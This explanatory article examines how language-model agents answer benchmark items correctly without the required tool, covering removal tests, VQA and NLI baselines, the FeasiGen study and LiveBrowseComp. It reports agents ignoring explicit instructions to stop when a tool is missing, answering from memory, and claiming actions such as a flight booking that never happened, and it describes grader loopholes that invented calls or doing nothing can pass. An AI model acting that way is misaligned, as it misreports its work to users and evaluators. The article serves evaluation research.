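# Dataset overfitting in language-model agents that answer correctly without the required tool

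## How agents are tested, and how a right answer can arise without the tool

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring each one. Many benchmarks are designed to test tool use. The designer writes tasks that nobody could properly complete without a certain tool, then treats the score as a measure of how well the agent uses that tool.

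A removal test checks whether tasks need the tool. The tester takes the tool away and runs the same tasks again. If the tasks need the tool, accuracy should fall to about the level expected from guessing, but it often stays well above that. One explanation is dataset overfitting, meaning success that depends on one dataset's items or regularities and does not carry over to equivalent new tasks. There are several other explanations, some of them benign. A right answer without the tool shows that the item fails to measure tool use, but it does not by itself show that the agent cannot use the tool or that the model memorised the item.

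### A refund, with the database and without it

Suppose a shop wants to test a customer-service agent. The agent's instructions contain one rule, that a customer who returns opened goods within 30 days gets back 85% of the price paid. A customer writes that she opened order 4417, an e-reader, and sent it back within the week, and she asks how much her refund will be. Her message does not mention the price. The agent has one tool, a database lookup. To use it, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text containing the tool's name and the order number. The surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, which now shows one e-reader bought for $120. The model multiplies 120 by 0.85 and reports a refund of $102.

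A benchmark item consists of the instructions, the message, the database record and the stored right answer. Most of the other terms used here come from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A trial is one attempt at an item, and its transcript is the complete record of that attempt, including every tool call and result. A grader is the logic that scores the trial. An automatic grader does this without a person, and here it is a line of code that compares the agent's figure with 102. The agent harness is the software that passes tool calls back and forth, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

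Anthropic also separates what an agent claims from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the reservations database contains no booking. The refund item has no such outcome to check because it asks only for a number, and a correct number doesn't show how the agent got it. If the item told the agent to pay the refund, a grader could check the shop's records, and an agent without access to those records would be very unlikely to pass.

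The lookup is the critical tool, meaning that nobody can properly complete the task without it. If the lookup is removed and the item is run again, the agent should reply that it cannot determine the answer, but there are at least six ways it can still arrive at $102.

The model may have memorised the answer if someone published the benchmark with its answers and that page ended up in the model's training text. Large models have ample capacity for this. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needed to store arbitrary facts grows in proportion to the number of facts. They cite measurements showing that models can store around 2 bits per parameter in practice. If each answer is a whole-dollar refund with a thousand possible values, storing it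 takes about 10 bits. Storing 200 such answers would then take about 2,000 bits, or the capacity of 1,000 parameters, and these models have billions.

A model can also use general knowledge to answer a test item correctly without the tool, even if it never saw that item in training. Suppose the customer names a popular e-reader that sells everywhere for $120. A model that has read reviews and advertisements can recall the list price, apply the refund rule and calculate $102. This assumes that she paid full price, so the refund would be wrong if she had used a voucher.

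An agent can also answer from question cues, which are features of the wording, the options or patterns in the dataset that point to the answer without the required evidence. If the customer adds that $18 is a lot to lose for opening a box, the agent can work out the $120 price from the 15% fee instead of looking it up. A cue can also be spread over a whole dataset, so that no single item reveals the answer. An author who makes up prices tends to reuse a few of them, and if most orders cost $120, then $102 is a good guess throughout the dataset.

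An agent is more likely to pass by luck when a test allows several attempts and requires only one success. Anthropic describes two ways of scoring repeated attempts: pass@k, the likelihood that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the likelihood that all k do. If the refund item had four answer options and an agent guessed at random and independently each time, it would have a 68% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.75⁴) and a 0.4% chance of passing all four (0.25⁴).

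The last two ways a right answer can arise without the tool come from flaws in the test. First, the tester may leave a substitute tool in place. For example, the agent may still be able to search the shop's mail and find the price in the order confirmation. An agent that does this has answered legitimately, and the item was never infeasible. Second, the grader may accept an answer it should reject. Code that looks for "102" anywhere in the reply will pass an agent that correctly writes that it cannot see the order but that a customer who paid $120 would get $102. If the right action is to refuse a refund, a grader that only checks that the database is unchanged will pass any agent that does nothing.

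A transcript quickly shows whether an agent searched the mail or misread a reply. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses transcripts alongside pass rates, in part because bugs can make a capable agent fail. But when a model answers from memory, general knowledge or a cue, the transcript may contain only the answer. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test includes a grader that requires certain tool calls, including an identity check, and would reject a figure produced without them. Even so, a tool call is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. Houliston and colleagues trained small models from scratch to look up facts in a database. When the training data held fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models memorised those databases and did worse on new ones than a model that returns the same value for every query.

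### Four quantities

A benchmark might test an agent, whose only tool is a database, on 200 refund questions with four amounts to choose from in each. The agent might answer 160 correctly with the database and 60 without it.

- Closed-book accuracy is the share of items answered correctly with all tools removed, from the model's parameters and the question alone: 60 / 200 = 30%.
- Tool gain is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it, in percentage points: 80 − 30 = 50 points.
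- Retained share is accuracy without the tool divided by accuracy with it: 30 / 80 = 37.5%.
- Chance floor is the accuracy that blind guessing would reach on the same items: with four equally likely options, 50 / 200 = 25%.

Random guessing would earn 25 of the 30 points the agent scores without the database, so the retained share of more than a third overstates how much of the agent's success never needed the database. The other 5 points could also be luck, because a random guesser would get 60 or more of these 200 items right about 6% of the time. A guesser can also do better than random by always choosing the option that is most often correct. If that option is correct on 80 of the 200 items, this strategy scores 40%, which is higher than the agent's 30%.

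A small tool gain is also ambiguous. If an agent scores 30% both with and without the database, the items may not need it, or the agent may be unable to use it. If a tester hides one tool but leaves others available, the result is not closed-book accuracy, because the other tools may have contributed.

### Where the removal test comes from

The idea is older than agents. In visual question answering, a program answers a question about a picture, and researchers noticed early that the picture made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), the best model on a dataset called DAQUAR answered 19.43% of the questions correctly, and a version that ignored the image answered 17.15%, a retained share of 88%. *VQA* (2015) introduced a much larger dataset and found a similar pattern. Accuracy was 57.75% with the image, 50.39% from the question alone, and 29.66% for answering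 "yes" to everything. On questions beginning "How many", adding the image lowered accuracy from 43.78% to 40.33%.

General knowledge accounts for some of the models' accuracy without the image. The *VQA* paper gives the example of a banana's colour, which can be answered without a photograph. People have general knowledge too, but when both papers asked them to answer without looking, they scored 7.86% on DAQUAR and 40.81% on VQA, clearly less than the models that ignored the image. Exact-match scoring lowers people's results somewhat, since a person may phrase a right answer differently. The more important difference is probably that the models had trained on thousands of other questions from the same dataset and had learned its patterns.

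Those habits were strong. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". The people who wrote the questions could see the picture, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, examined 263 questions that were each asked about at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one model gave the same answer on at least half the images. Repeating an answer often made sense. For example, "What covers the ground?" was asked only about images in which snow covered the ground.

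By 2017 researchers had run the same kind of test on pure text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies from that year on a task in which a model picks the right ending for a short story. Models trained on the endings alone achieved the best results of the time. The paper's own study concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, the best-known dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common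 label. The crowd workers had taken shortcuts when writing the hypotheses. For example, one contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she is not taking money for her sticks. Across the dataset, negation words were associated with contradictions, and vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with hypotheses that follow from the premise.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them but not on the other four, so the leak is not inevitable. On one of the six, it reached 86.57%, while the best published system with access to both sentences had 80.6%. They also distinguished models that answer from knowledge of the world, which understand at least some language, from models that answer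 from statistical irregularities in the data, which do not.

None of this meant that the full systems had no ability to infer. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall 86.5% was inflated, but 72.7% on a three-way choice is a long way above guessing. (The hard items may contain other cues, as the researchers themselves warn.)

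Hypothesis-only models remain a standard check, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), but a dataset can pass this check and still be solvable by a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a deliberately absurd version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is replaced by the label itself. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, yet a model that sees both parts can score 100% by copying the label from the premise. The refund benchmark would have this flaw if the database record included the refund already calculated. Closed-book accuracy would be low and the tool gain would be large, but the benchmark would not test whether the agent can apply the 85% rule.

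### Contamination and dataset overfitting

Researchers trained these early models on one portion of a dataset and tested them on another, which made it easy for the models to learn patterns particular to that dataset. Today's agents usually have no such training, so researchers first suspect contamination, the presence of benchmark items, answers or close copies in the model's training data. Contamination differs from dataset overfitting, which concerns what the model's success depends on rather than what went into the model. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. When a model overfits, its benchmark accuracy is higher than its generalized accuracy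 for a reason other than chance.

Visual question answering models can overfit a dataset without having seen its test items. To balance the VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues had workers find, for most questions, a similar picture with a different answer. The strongest model trained on the original data fell from 60.36% on the original test questions to 54.22% on the balanced ones, and the question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. The loss of cues that helped models guess answers from the questions may not explain the strongest model's whole drop, because the new pictures closely resembled the originals and were harder to tell apart. Retraining it on an equal amount of balanced data raised its score only to 56.08%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) instead rearranged the existing data so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and testing.

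Conversely, a contaminated benchmark can still produce a sound score. Suppose all 200 items in the refund benchmark, including the answers, leaked into a model's training text. The agent scores 80% on them with the database, and 80% again on 200 new orders of the same kind that the tester invents. With the database hidden, it replies that it cannot see the order. The original score is sound because the agent reads the record whether or not the answer was in its training text.

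The two problems also need different remedies. An evaluation programme at NIST keeps its test data unpublished, which removes the potential for contamination but doesn't stop a model from relying on habits learned from similar data. If the unpublished refund items mostly cost $120, like those in a published practice set, a model that trained on the practice set will do well on them without a database. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) used "datasets overfitting" to describe correct answers that agents gave with the critical tool hidden. Such answers don't establish whether the items had leaked or whether the success would carry over to new ones.

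## Function-calling agents with the critical tool hidden

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether function-calling agents notice that they lack a tool they need and stop, or carry on. They did not set out to study overfitting. The agents' tools are functions, such as a database lookup or a command that books a flight. In May 2026, the researchers released FeasiGen, a procedure that makes solvable benchmark tasks impossible by hiding tools. They ran nine models on 1,036 of these tasks, and even the best model carried on with almost a quarter of them.

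They also reported that the models completed many of the impossible tasks correctly, a possible sign of overfitting. The evidence that agents overlook missing tools is good, but the evidence for correct completions is much weaker and may only reflect a mislabelled table.

### How FeasiGen makes a task impossible

The tasks come from four public benchmarks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model writes the right function call for a request, and includes some longer, multi-step tasks. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes requests that need online services from an older benchmark, ToolBench, and adds a server that stands in for services that no longer work. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) contains dialogues written around 73 everyday tools, such as weather forecasts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and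 colleagues, 2024) has the agent handle customer service for a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. BFCL supplied 445 of the impossible tasks, StableToolBench 300, API-Bank 184 and τ-bench 107.

FeasiGen starts from tasks that agents can solve. Three models attempt each task with every tool available, and the procedure keeps the transcripts of their successful attempts. It lists the tools that each model called and treats a tool as critical if it appears on every list. If A, B and C are the sets of tools that the three models used, the hidden set is their intersection:

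M = A ∩ B ∩ C

The agent under test then receives only the remaining tools, T′ = T \ M, where T is the full set.

In the refund example from the previous section, one model might call only the database lookup, another the lookup and a calculator, and a third the lookup and a search of the shop's policies. FeasiGen hides the lookup because it is the only tool all three used. If one model had found the price in the shop's mail instead, the three would have no tool in common and FeasiGen would hide nothing. The rule is cautious because it never hides a tool that at least one successful agent did without. It can still fail if all three models happen to use the lookup when searching the mail would also work, because the task then remains solvable with the lookup hidden.

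Two annotators with experience building tool-using agents checked a sample of 283 tasks to see how often the remaining tools could still do the job. For each task, they looked at both the hidden and the remaining tools. They agreed on 271 tasks and settled the other 12 by discussion. They confirmed 268 of the 283 tasks (94.7%) as impossible with the remaining tools.

The other 15 tasks were errors. In eight of them, an equivalent tool remained. For instance, FeasiGen hid a dictionary in an API-Bank task but left a wiki and a search engine. In two τ-bench tasks, the request already contained what the hidden tool would have fetched, such as a customer ID that the tool would have looked up from an email address. The annotators gave no clear reason for the last five. If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks were still solvable.

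The annotators considered whether another tool could replace the hidden one, but not whether a model could manage without any tool, which it sometimes can. A model can define most English words without a dictionary. One StableToolBench request apparently needed a tool that generates UUIDs, which are long random identifiers, but a model can write a string in the right format itself (though it won't be properly random). So a model may be able to use general knowledge to answer a task that counts as impossible here.

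Before each task, a message instructed every model to assess whether the available tools were sufficient. If a required tool was missing, the model was to reply only with the word STOP and a short description of what was missing. The message also prohibited substituting its own knowledge for a missing tool or attempting workarounds with unrelated tools. An agent that defines a word from memory therefore violates these instructions, even if the definition is correct.

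Cheng and colleagues counted a run as stopping if the final reply contained the STOP signal or an equivalent phrase, such as a statement that the required tool was not available. They counted every other run as continuing.

### How often the agents carried on

The main measure is the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent fails to stop. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it ranged from 23.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B came close to GPT-5.5 at 24.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong model on ordinary tasks, continued 54.6% of the time. These agents had explicit instructions to look for missing tools, so agents without such instructions would probably have higher rates. The roughly 5% of tasks that turned out to be solvable are too few to explain rates this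 high.

Runs that continued also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped, depending on the model (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Models used between 1,300 and 3,800 tokens on average when they stopped, and between 3,900 and 10,300 when they continued.

Larger models were not reliably better at stopping. The largest Qwen model had the lowest rate in its family, at 44.7%, but Qwen3.5-27B (48.9%) did better than Qwen3.5-35B (61.1%) and Qwen3.5-122B (57.8%). The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the rate rose from the 70B model to the 405B model. The transcripts suggest this was because the larger model tended to offer partial answers or conditional suggestions instead of refusing. Among runs with no tool calls, it ended in an explicit refusal 63–76% of the time, compared with 80–88%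 for the smaller model.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they switched on Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it replies. The rate fell by 14.6 points in each of two mid-sized models, from 75.7% to 61.1% and from 72.4% to 57.8%. In the largest model it rose from 40.0% to 44.7%, almost entirely because of StableToolBench. On that benchmark, the reasoning version tended to add helpful extras, such as a list of outside services the user could try, while the non-reasoning version replied only that it had no suitable tool.

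The false continue rate therefore combines agents that did not detect that the tool was missing with agents that may have detected it but tried to help anyway. Both are failures for someone who needs the agent to stop, but they need different fixes. An agent recommending an outside service is very different from one acting as if it has booked a flight.

The largest improvement came from dividing the work between two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies the capabilities it requires, and an executor then makes the calls. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair continued on only 2.6%. The choice of planner mattered much more than that of executor. This fits the idea that a model notices a missing tool more easily when it has to list what it needs before it starts.

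However, the pairs attempted only impossible tasks, so a planner that always replied STOP would score a perfect 0% and be useless in practice. Qwen3.5-122B scored exactly 0% on τ-bench when it planned for GPT-5.5. Without runs on the original tasks, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to stop. Cheng and colleagues report combined scores for the pairs, but for the solvable half they used the results of the executor working alone.

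These results support the conclusion that agents are poor at recognising when they lack a necessary tool, even when told to check. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agents that continued ever reached a right answer. Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) take up the same problem in *Agentic Abstention*, which studies whether agents stop when a task is infeasible, contradictory or missing information that they cannot recover.

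### The runs listed as correct completions

Cheng and colleagues give a table of what they call false positives, impossible tasks that each model "correctly completed" despite the missing tools. They checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 the agent had gone straight to a final answer "without invoking any required tools". They suggest data contamination as one possible explanation, because the tasks come from public datasets and the models may have memorised the expected outputs during training. They did not test this. They conclude that success rates on existing benchmarks may partly overestimate what agents can do.

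The table below gives their counts, together with each model's average false continue rate. The number of impossible tasks stands beside each benchmark's name.

| Model | BFCL (445) | StableToolBench (300) | API-Bank (184) | τ-bench (107) | Average false continue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 39 | 40 | 38 | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 115 | 93 | 28 | 27 | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 115 | 126 | 80 | 72 | 44.7% |
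| Qwen3.5-27B | 120 | 135 | 83 | 84 | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128 | 122 | 102 | 100 | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 131 | 133 | 90 | 106 | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 171 | 143 | 109 | 92 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 168 | 185 | 98 | 98 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 221 | 206 | 147 | 104 | 73.9% |

The counts and the rates are the same data, since each of the 36 counts equals a false continue rate multiplied by the size of the benchmark. For example, Qwen3.5-9B had a false continue rate of 49.7% on BFCL, and 49.7% of 445 is 221, the number of BFCL tasks it supposedly completed correctly. Dividing GPT-5.5's four counts by the benchmark sizes gives rates of 23.8%, 13.0%, 21.7% and 35.5%, which average 23.5%.

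So the table appears to list every run that continued, not just those with answers verified as correct. The numbers would also match if every run that continued had produced a correct result. But that would mean nine models never made a mistake after ignoring a missing tool, on benchmarks where they often fail even with all the tools available.

τ-bench shows how implausible that is. Qwen3.5-9B solved 19.4% of the original tasks, which corresponds to 32 of the benchmark's 165. If the table really showed correct completions, it would have solved 104 of the 107 impossible ones. Its retained share would be about 500%. If each impossible task came from a different original, then at least 72 of its successes would be on tasks that it failed with every tool available and solved once a necessary tool had gone.

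Cheng and colleagues also treat these runs as failures elsewhere in the paper. When they compare token use, they describe continuing on an impossible task as "task failure", and they write that a model which misses the problem produces incorrect outcomes. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen model continued on 126 of the 300 StableToolBench tasks (42.0%), and they characterise these runs by unhelpful extras such as lists of outside services. However, they list the same 126 runs in the table as correct completions.

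The τ-bench results also look odd because GPT-5.5 solved so few of the original tasks. Cheng and colleagues report a combined score that credits an agent for stopping on impossible tasks and for succeeding on original ones. GPT-5.5 scored 37.1%. It stopped on 69 of the 107 impossible tasks, so it must have solved about 32 (19%) of the 165 originals, since (69 + 32) / 272 = 37.1%. The far smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved the same number, and GPT-4o, a much older model, solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues.

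One possible explanation is that the new study ran τ-bench without the simulated customer. None of its runs lasted longer than ten turns. The annotators also found a customer's ID in the prompt, whereas the original design hides the customer's instructions from the agent, which has to ask for the details. With no customer to answer, an agent might well end its run by asking for the order number. That reply contains no STOP, so it would count as continuing, which would help explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 106 of 107 tasks. This is a guess, and the instruction to look for missing tools might also have made the agents give up on tasks they could have solved. Either way, the τ-bench figures are weak evidence for any claim about memorised answers.

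The mislabelling is a strong inference from the published numbers, but the public code does not yet confirm it or rule it out. On 29 May 2026, the repository had three commits and no releases. Its front page had little more than the paper's title and a note that the README was under construction, with no explanation of how the correct completions were counted.

If the table instead lists every run that continued, the figure of 91 out of 100 would mean that most agents that failed to stop wrote some kind of reply rather than calling tools. These replies could include correct answers from memory, but also wrong answers, invented data, partial answers and advice. It is hardly surprising that the agents did not call the critical tools, because FeasiGen had hidden them.

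### What the benchmarks' own graders would accept

Some of the runs may still have ended in a correct result, though how many could have depends on what each benchmark's grader checks. An agent might pass by answering without any function call, as most of the agents in the hand-checked cases seem to have done. It might also invent a call to the hidden tool, either by guessing the function's name from the request or remembering it from the published benchmark.

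For single requests in BFCL, the grader compares the model's function call with a stored one. It parses both calls into syntax trees, which separate the function's name from its arguments, so differences in formatting don't matter. EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, the documentation for a testing toolkit that includes the benchmark, describes checks on the names, types and structure of the parameters. A direct answer fails because it contains no call to compare. An invented call could pass if it had the right function name and arguments, because the comparison does not require the tool to exist. To catch it, the grader would need a separate check against the list of available tools.

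Other parts of BFCL are stricter. Some run the call to see whether it works, and in longer conversations the grader checks the state of the simulated system after every turn. An invented call can succeed in these parts only if FeasiGen removed the tool from the agent's list but left it working in the underlying software. BFCL also contains its own tasks with missing functions.

API-Bank works in much the same way. Li and colleagues run the model's calls and accept one if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. They score the written reply separately with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a reference reply. An agent that recites a weather report from memory might get a decent ROUGE-L score, but it would get no credit for the call because it didn't make one.

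The grader in τ-bench multiplies two scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 only if the shop's or airline's database ends up identical to the stored goal. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the required information. In one published task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but may be able to do only one of these, and asks how much each would save. To pass, the agent must file exactly one return, with the correct order number, ten-digit item number and payment method, and its messages must include 54.04 and 41.64.

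Memorising the published solution could help an agent pass this task, depending on which tool FeasiGen hid. If it hid the tool that looks up orders, the agent could fill in the item number from memory, file the return and pass. If it hid the tool that files returns, memorisation would not help, because the database would stay unchanged. Inventing a call to the hidden tool would not change the database either, unless the tool still worked while hidden. However, if a task's correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing gets the first score. It also gets the second if the task requires no particular figures in the reply.

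A direct answer has the best chance of passing on StableToolBench. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether the agent's answer solves the request. A later version, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), adds a score based only on the request and the final answer, on the reasoning that users care much more about the answer than about how the model reached it. The evaluator for that score agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. An evaluator that sees only the request and the answer cannot tell whether a film rating came from a database or whether the agent recalled it or made it up. If the hidden tool was a UUID generator, a string in the right format might pass.

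An agent that invented a call to a hidden tool could also receive a usable reply from the benchmark's server, if the study's software passed the call on. The server first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there isn't one, it tries the real service, and if that fails, it uses GPT-4 Turbo to imitate the service from its documentation. Cheng and colleagues would need to confirm that the software did not pass such calls on.

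Still, the judge does not accept every answer. In a small test, Guo and colleagues disabled 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools they had sampled, making each return a message that it had found nothing useful. Success rates fell considerably as more tools failed, so agents on this benchmark evidently get some benefit from their tools, at least with the models of early 2024.

Old scoring rules could also produce false successes. The original ToolBench passed any task that the judge considered unsolvable, whatever the agent answered. That rule would count nearly every run on FeasiGen's tasks as a success. Guo and colleagues avoided it by keeping only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a panel of three models judged solvable, and nothing suggests that Cheng and colleagues used it. Still, a count of successes on impossible tasks means little unless the grading rule is known.

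These rules roughly limit how many of the listed runs could be correct. Of the 3,955 runs in the table, 1,182 (about 30%) are from StableToolBench. If the agents called no required tool in around nine out of ten of the other 2,773, as in the hand-checked cases, most of those runs would fail under their own benchmark's rules. The number of genuine successes is therefore probably well below the number in the table, though it could be substantial on StableToolBench.

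To find the real number, someone would have to run each benchmark's original grader on the transcripts and count, for each model, the runs that continued and the runs that passed. The transcripts would also show any invented calls and whether the software responded to them. A person could then sort the passing runs into those where a substitute tool remained, those where the request already contained the answer, and those where the agent gave the answer with no visible source. Only runs in the last group would be candidates for memorisation, and general knowledge or a lucky guess could explain many of those too, so separating these causes would take further tests. Search agents are a better place to look for right answers without the tool, because researchers have removed the search engine and graded the models' answers.

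## Search agents with the search engine removed

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine and open the pages it returns. Developers often compare search agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that each identify something obscure through a series of clues. One question asks for the name of a learning institution that, among other things, held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The agent has to supply the name without a list of options, so a random guess is very unlikely to be correct.

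Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, removed the search tools and found that models still answered many BrowseComp questions. They also studied agents that could search, and concluded that these agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. The paper's term for this is intrinsic knowledge dependence. The evidence that models can answer BrowseComp questions without searching is strong. It is less clear how far agents rely on memory while they search, because those results have other plausible explanations.

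### Answering with no tools

Fan and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, which is a set of tasks for general assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many fields. Each model attempted each question four times, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right (pass@4).

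Closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark and averaged 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest, on BrowseComp-ZH. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools. Tools added 28.5 points, so the model reached 61% of its tool-assisted score without them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with them, so it reached only 29% of its tool-assisted score without them.

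These scores are higher than a single attempt would give. If MiniMax M2.5 got each of its solved questions right only once in four attempts, its accuracy per attempt would be about 11%. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Fan and colleagues switched off reasoning mode for DeepSeek in the closed-book test but left it on for the GLM and Kimi models. With reasoning on, DeepSeek might have answered more questions from memory, which would make its gain from tools smaller.

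On HLE, tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the six models. HLE's questions test expert knowledge and reasoning, so this small gain isn't a flaw in the benchmark. A high closed-book score is a problem only when people use the score with tools to measure search ability, as they do with BrowseComp.

A model that names the learning institution may have memorised the answer from a leaked copy of the benchmark, or it may have learned about the institution from ordinary web pages and matched the clues to it. Fan and colleagues stress that broad knowledge can be enough to answer uncontaminated questions, and that conventional contamination checks would miss this because they look for benchmark text in the training data.

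Closed-book accuracy can't distinguish between the two causes, because the model gives the same name either way. Contamination is a real possibility for BrowseComp. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that some BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data.

Broad knowledge alone also does not explain the differences between models well. MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, the fewest of any model whose size Fan and colleagues list. Without tools, it scored 44.5% on a subset of BrowseComp, while Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, scored 25.5%. Larger models can store more facts, so if broad knowledge were the whole explanation, one would expect them to score higher. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could differences in training or in how readily each model guesses.

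### Searching a library without the evidence

The next experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. Its creators labelled each document as supporting the answer, irrelevant, or a "hard negative", which looks relevant but doesn't help. Fan and colleagues deleted the supporting documents and let the agents search the rest.

All six models did worse than they had with no tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. Kimi K2.6 solved 2.3% of the questions, compared with 25.5% with no tools, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 8.0%, compared with 44.5%. Fan and colleagues argue that a robust agent would discount the unhelpful documents and keep its plausible answer. They think the agents were using search to confirm guesses and moved away from answers they already had when they found no confirmation.

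The hard negatives suggest a different explanation. An agent that finds a document matching several clues may reasonably prefer the candidate named there to one it only half remembers. If an agent guesses an institution and repeated searches find no trace of the events in the question, that would also normally count against the guess. The agents' default instructions did not mention that the documents they needed had been removed. Repeating the test with only irrelevant documents would show how much of the drop comes from misleading ones.

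The prompts differed too. The closed-book prompt instructed models to commit to their best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain. The default search-agent prompt instructed them to cross-check information, note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation (the Kimi models had their own prompt). An agent following the search prompt might report that it could not establish the answer even when it had a good guess, and the grader would mark that as wrong. Scoring by pass@4 widens the gap, because a model that always guesses can offer four different names and needs only one to be right. Agents that reached the limit on steps or text were asked for a final answer, but were told to base it on the information they had gathered.

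A test of this explanation would use the same prompt in both conditions and count wrong answers separately from missing ones. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that searching a library that lacks the evidence leads agents to give fewer correct answers, but it doesn't show why.

The 6.2% figure also limits what the closed-book scores imply about ordinary searching. If agents usually recalled an answer and gave it regardless of what they found, deleting the documents would have made little difference. Their success evidently depends on the documents, whether the agents use them to find an answer or to check one.

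### Where the queries come from

To try to establish which of these the agents were doing, Fan and colleagues then traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For example, a query naming a college originated in retrieval if the name first appeared in a document the agent had retrieved, and in the model if the name first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

More than half of each model's queries came from the model itself, and the share grew as the search went on. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a chart in which this share reaches 70–80%. After a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query. They also made little use of the good evidence they found. Fan and colleagues counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.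 The usage rate was 24.7% for GLM 5.1, 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, and in between for the other two models reported.

This may be a sign of memorization, but a query that originates in the model need not contain a remembered answer. BrowseComp's clues are often too vague to search for directly, so even a person who knows none of the answers has to propose candidates and check them. An agent might also combine two retrieved pages to work out a name that appears in neither, and its next query would be counted as originating in the model. The low rate of evidence use is harder to explain without memorization, although an agent that retrieves several documents supporting the same clue only needs one of them. Tracing human searchers' queries in the same way would provide a baseline for these percentages.

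### Questions about the previous 90 days

If models know too many of the answers, one remedy is to write new questions with answers newer than the models' training data. Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before they constructed it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They left out prominent events, which a model might learn about through late updates to its training, and facts that could still change, such as a film's box-office total.

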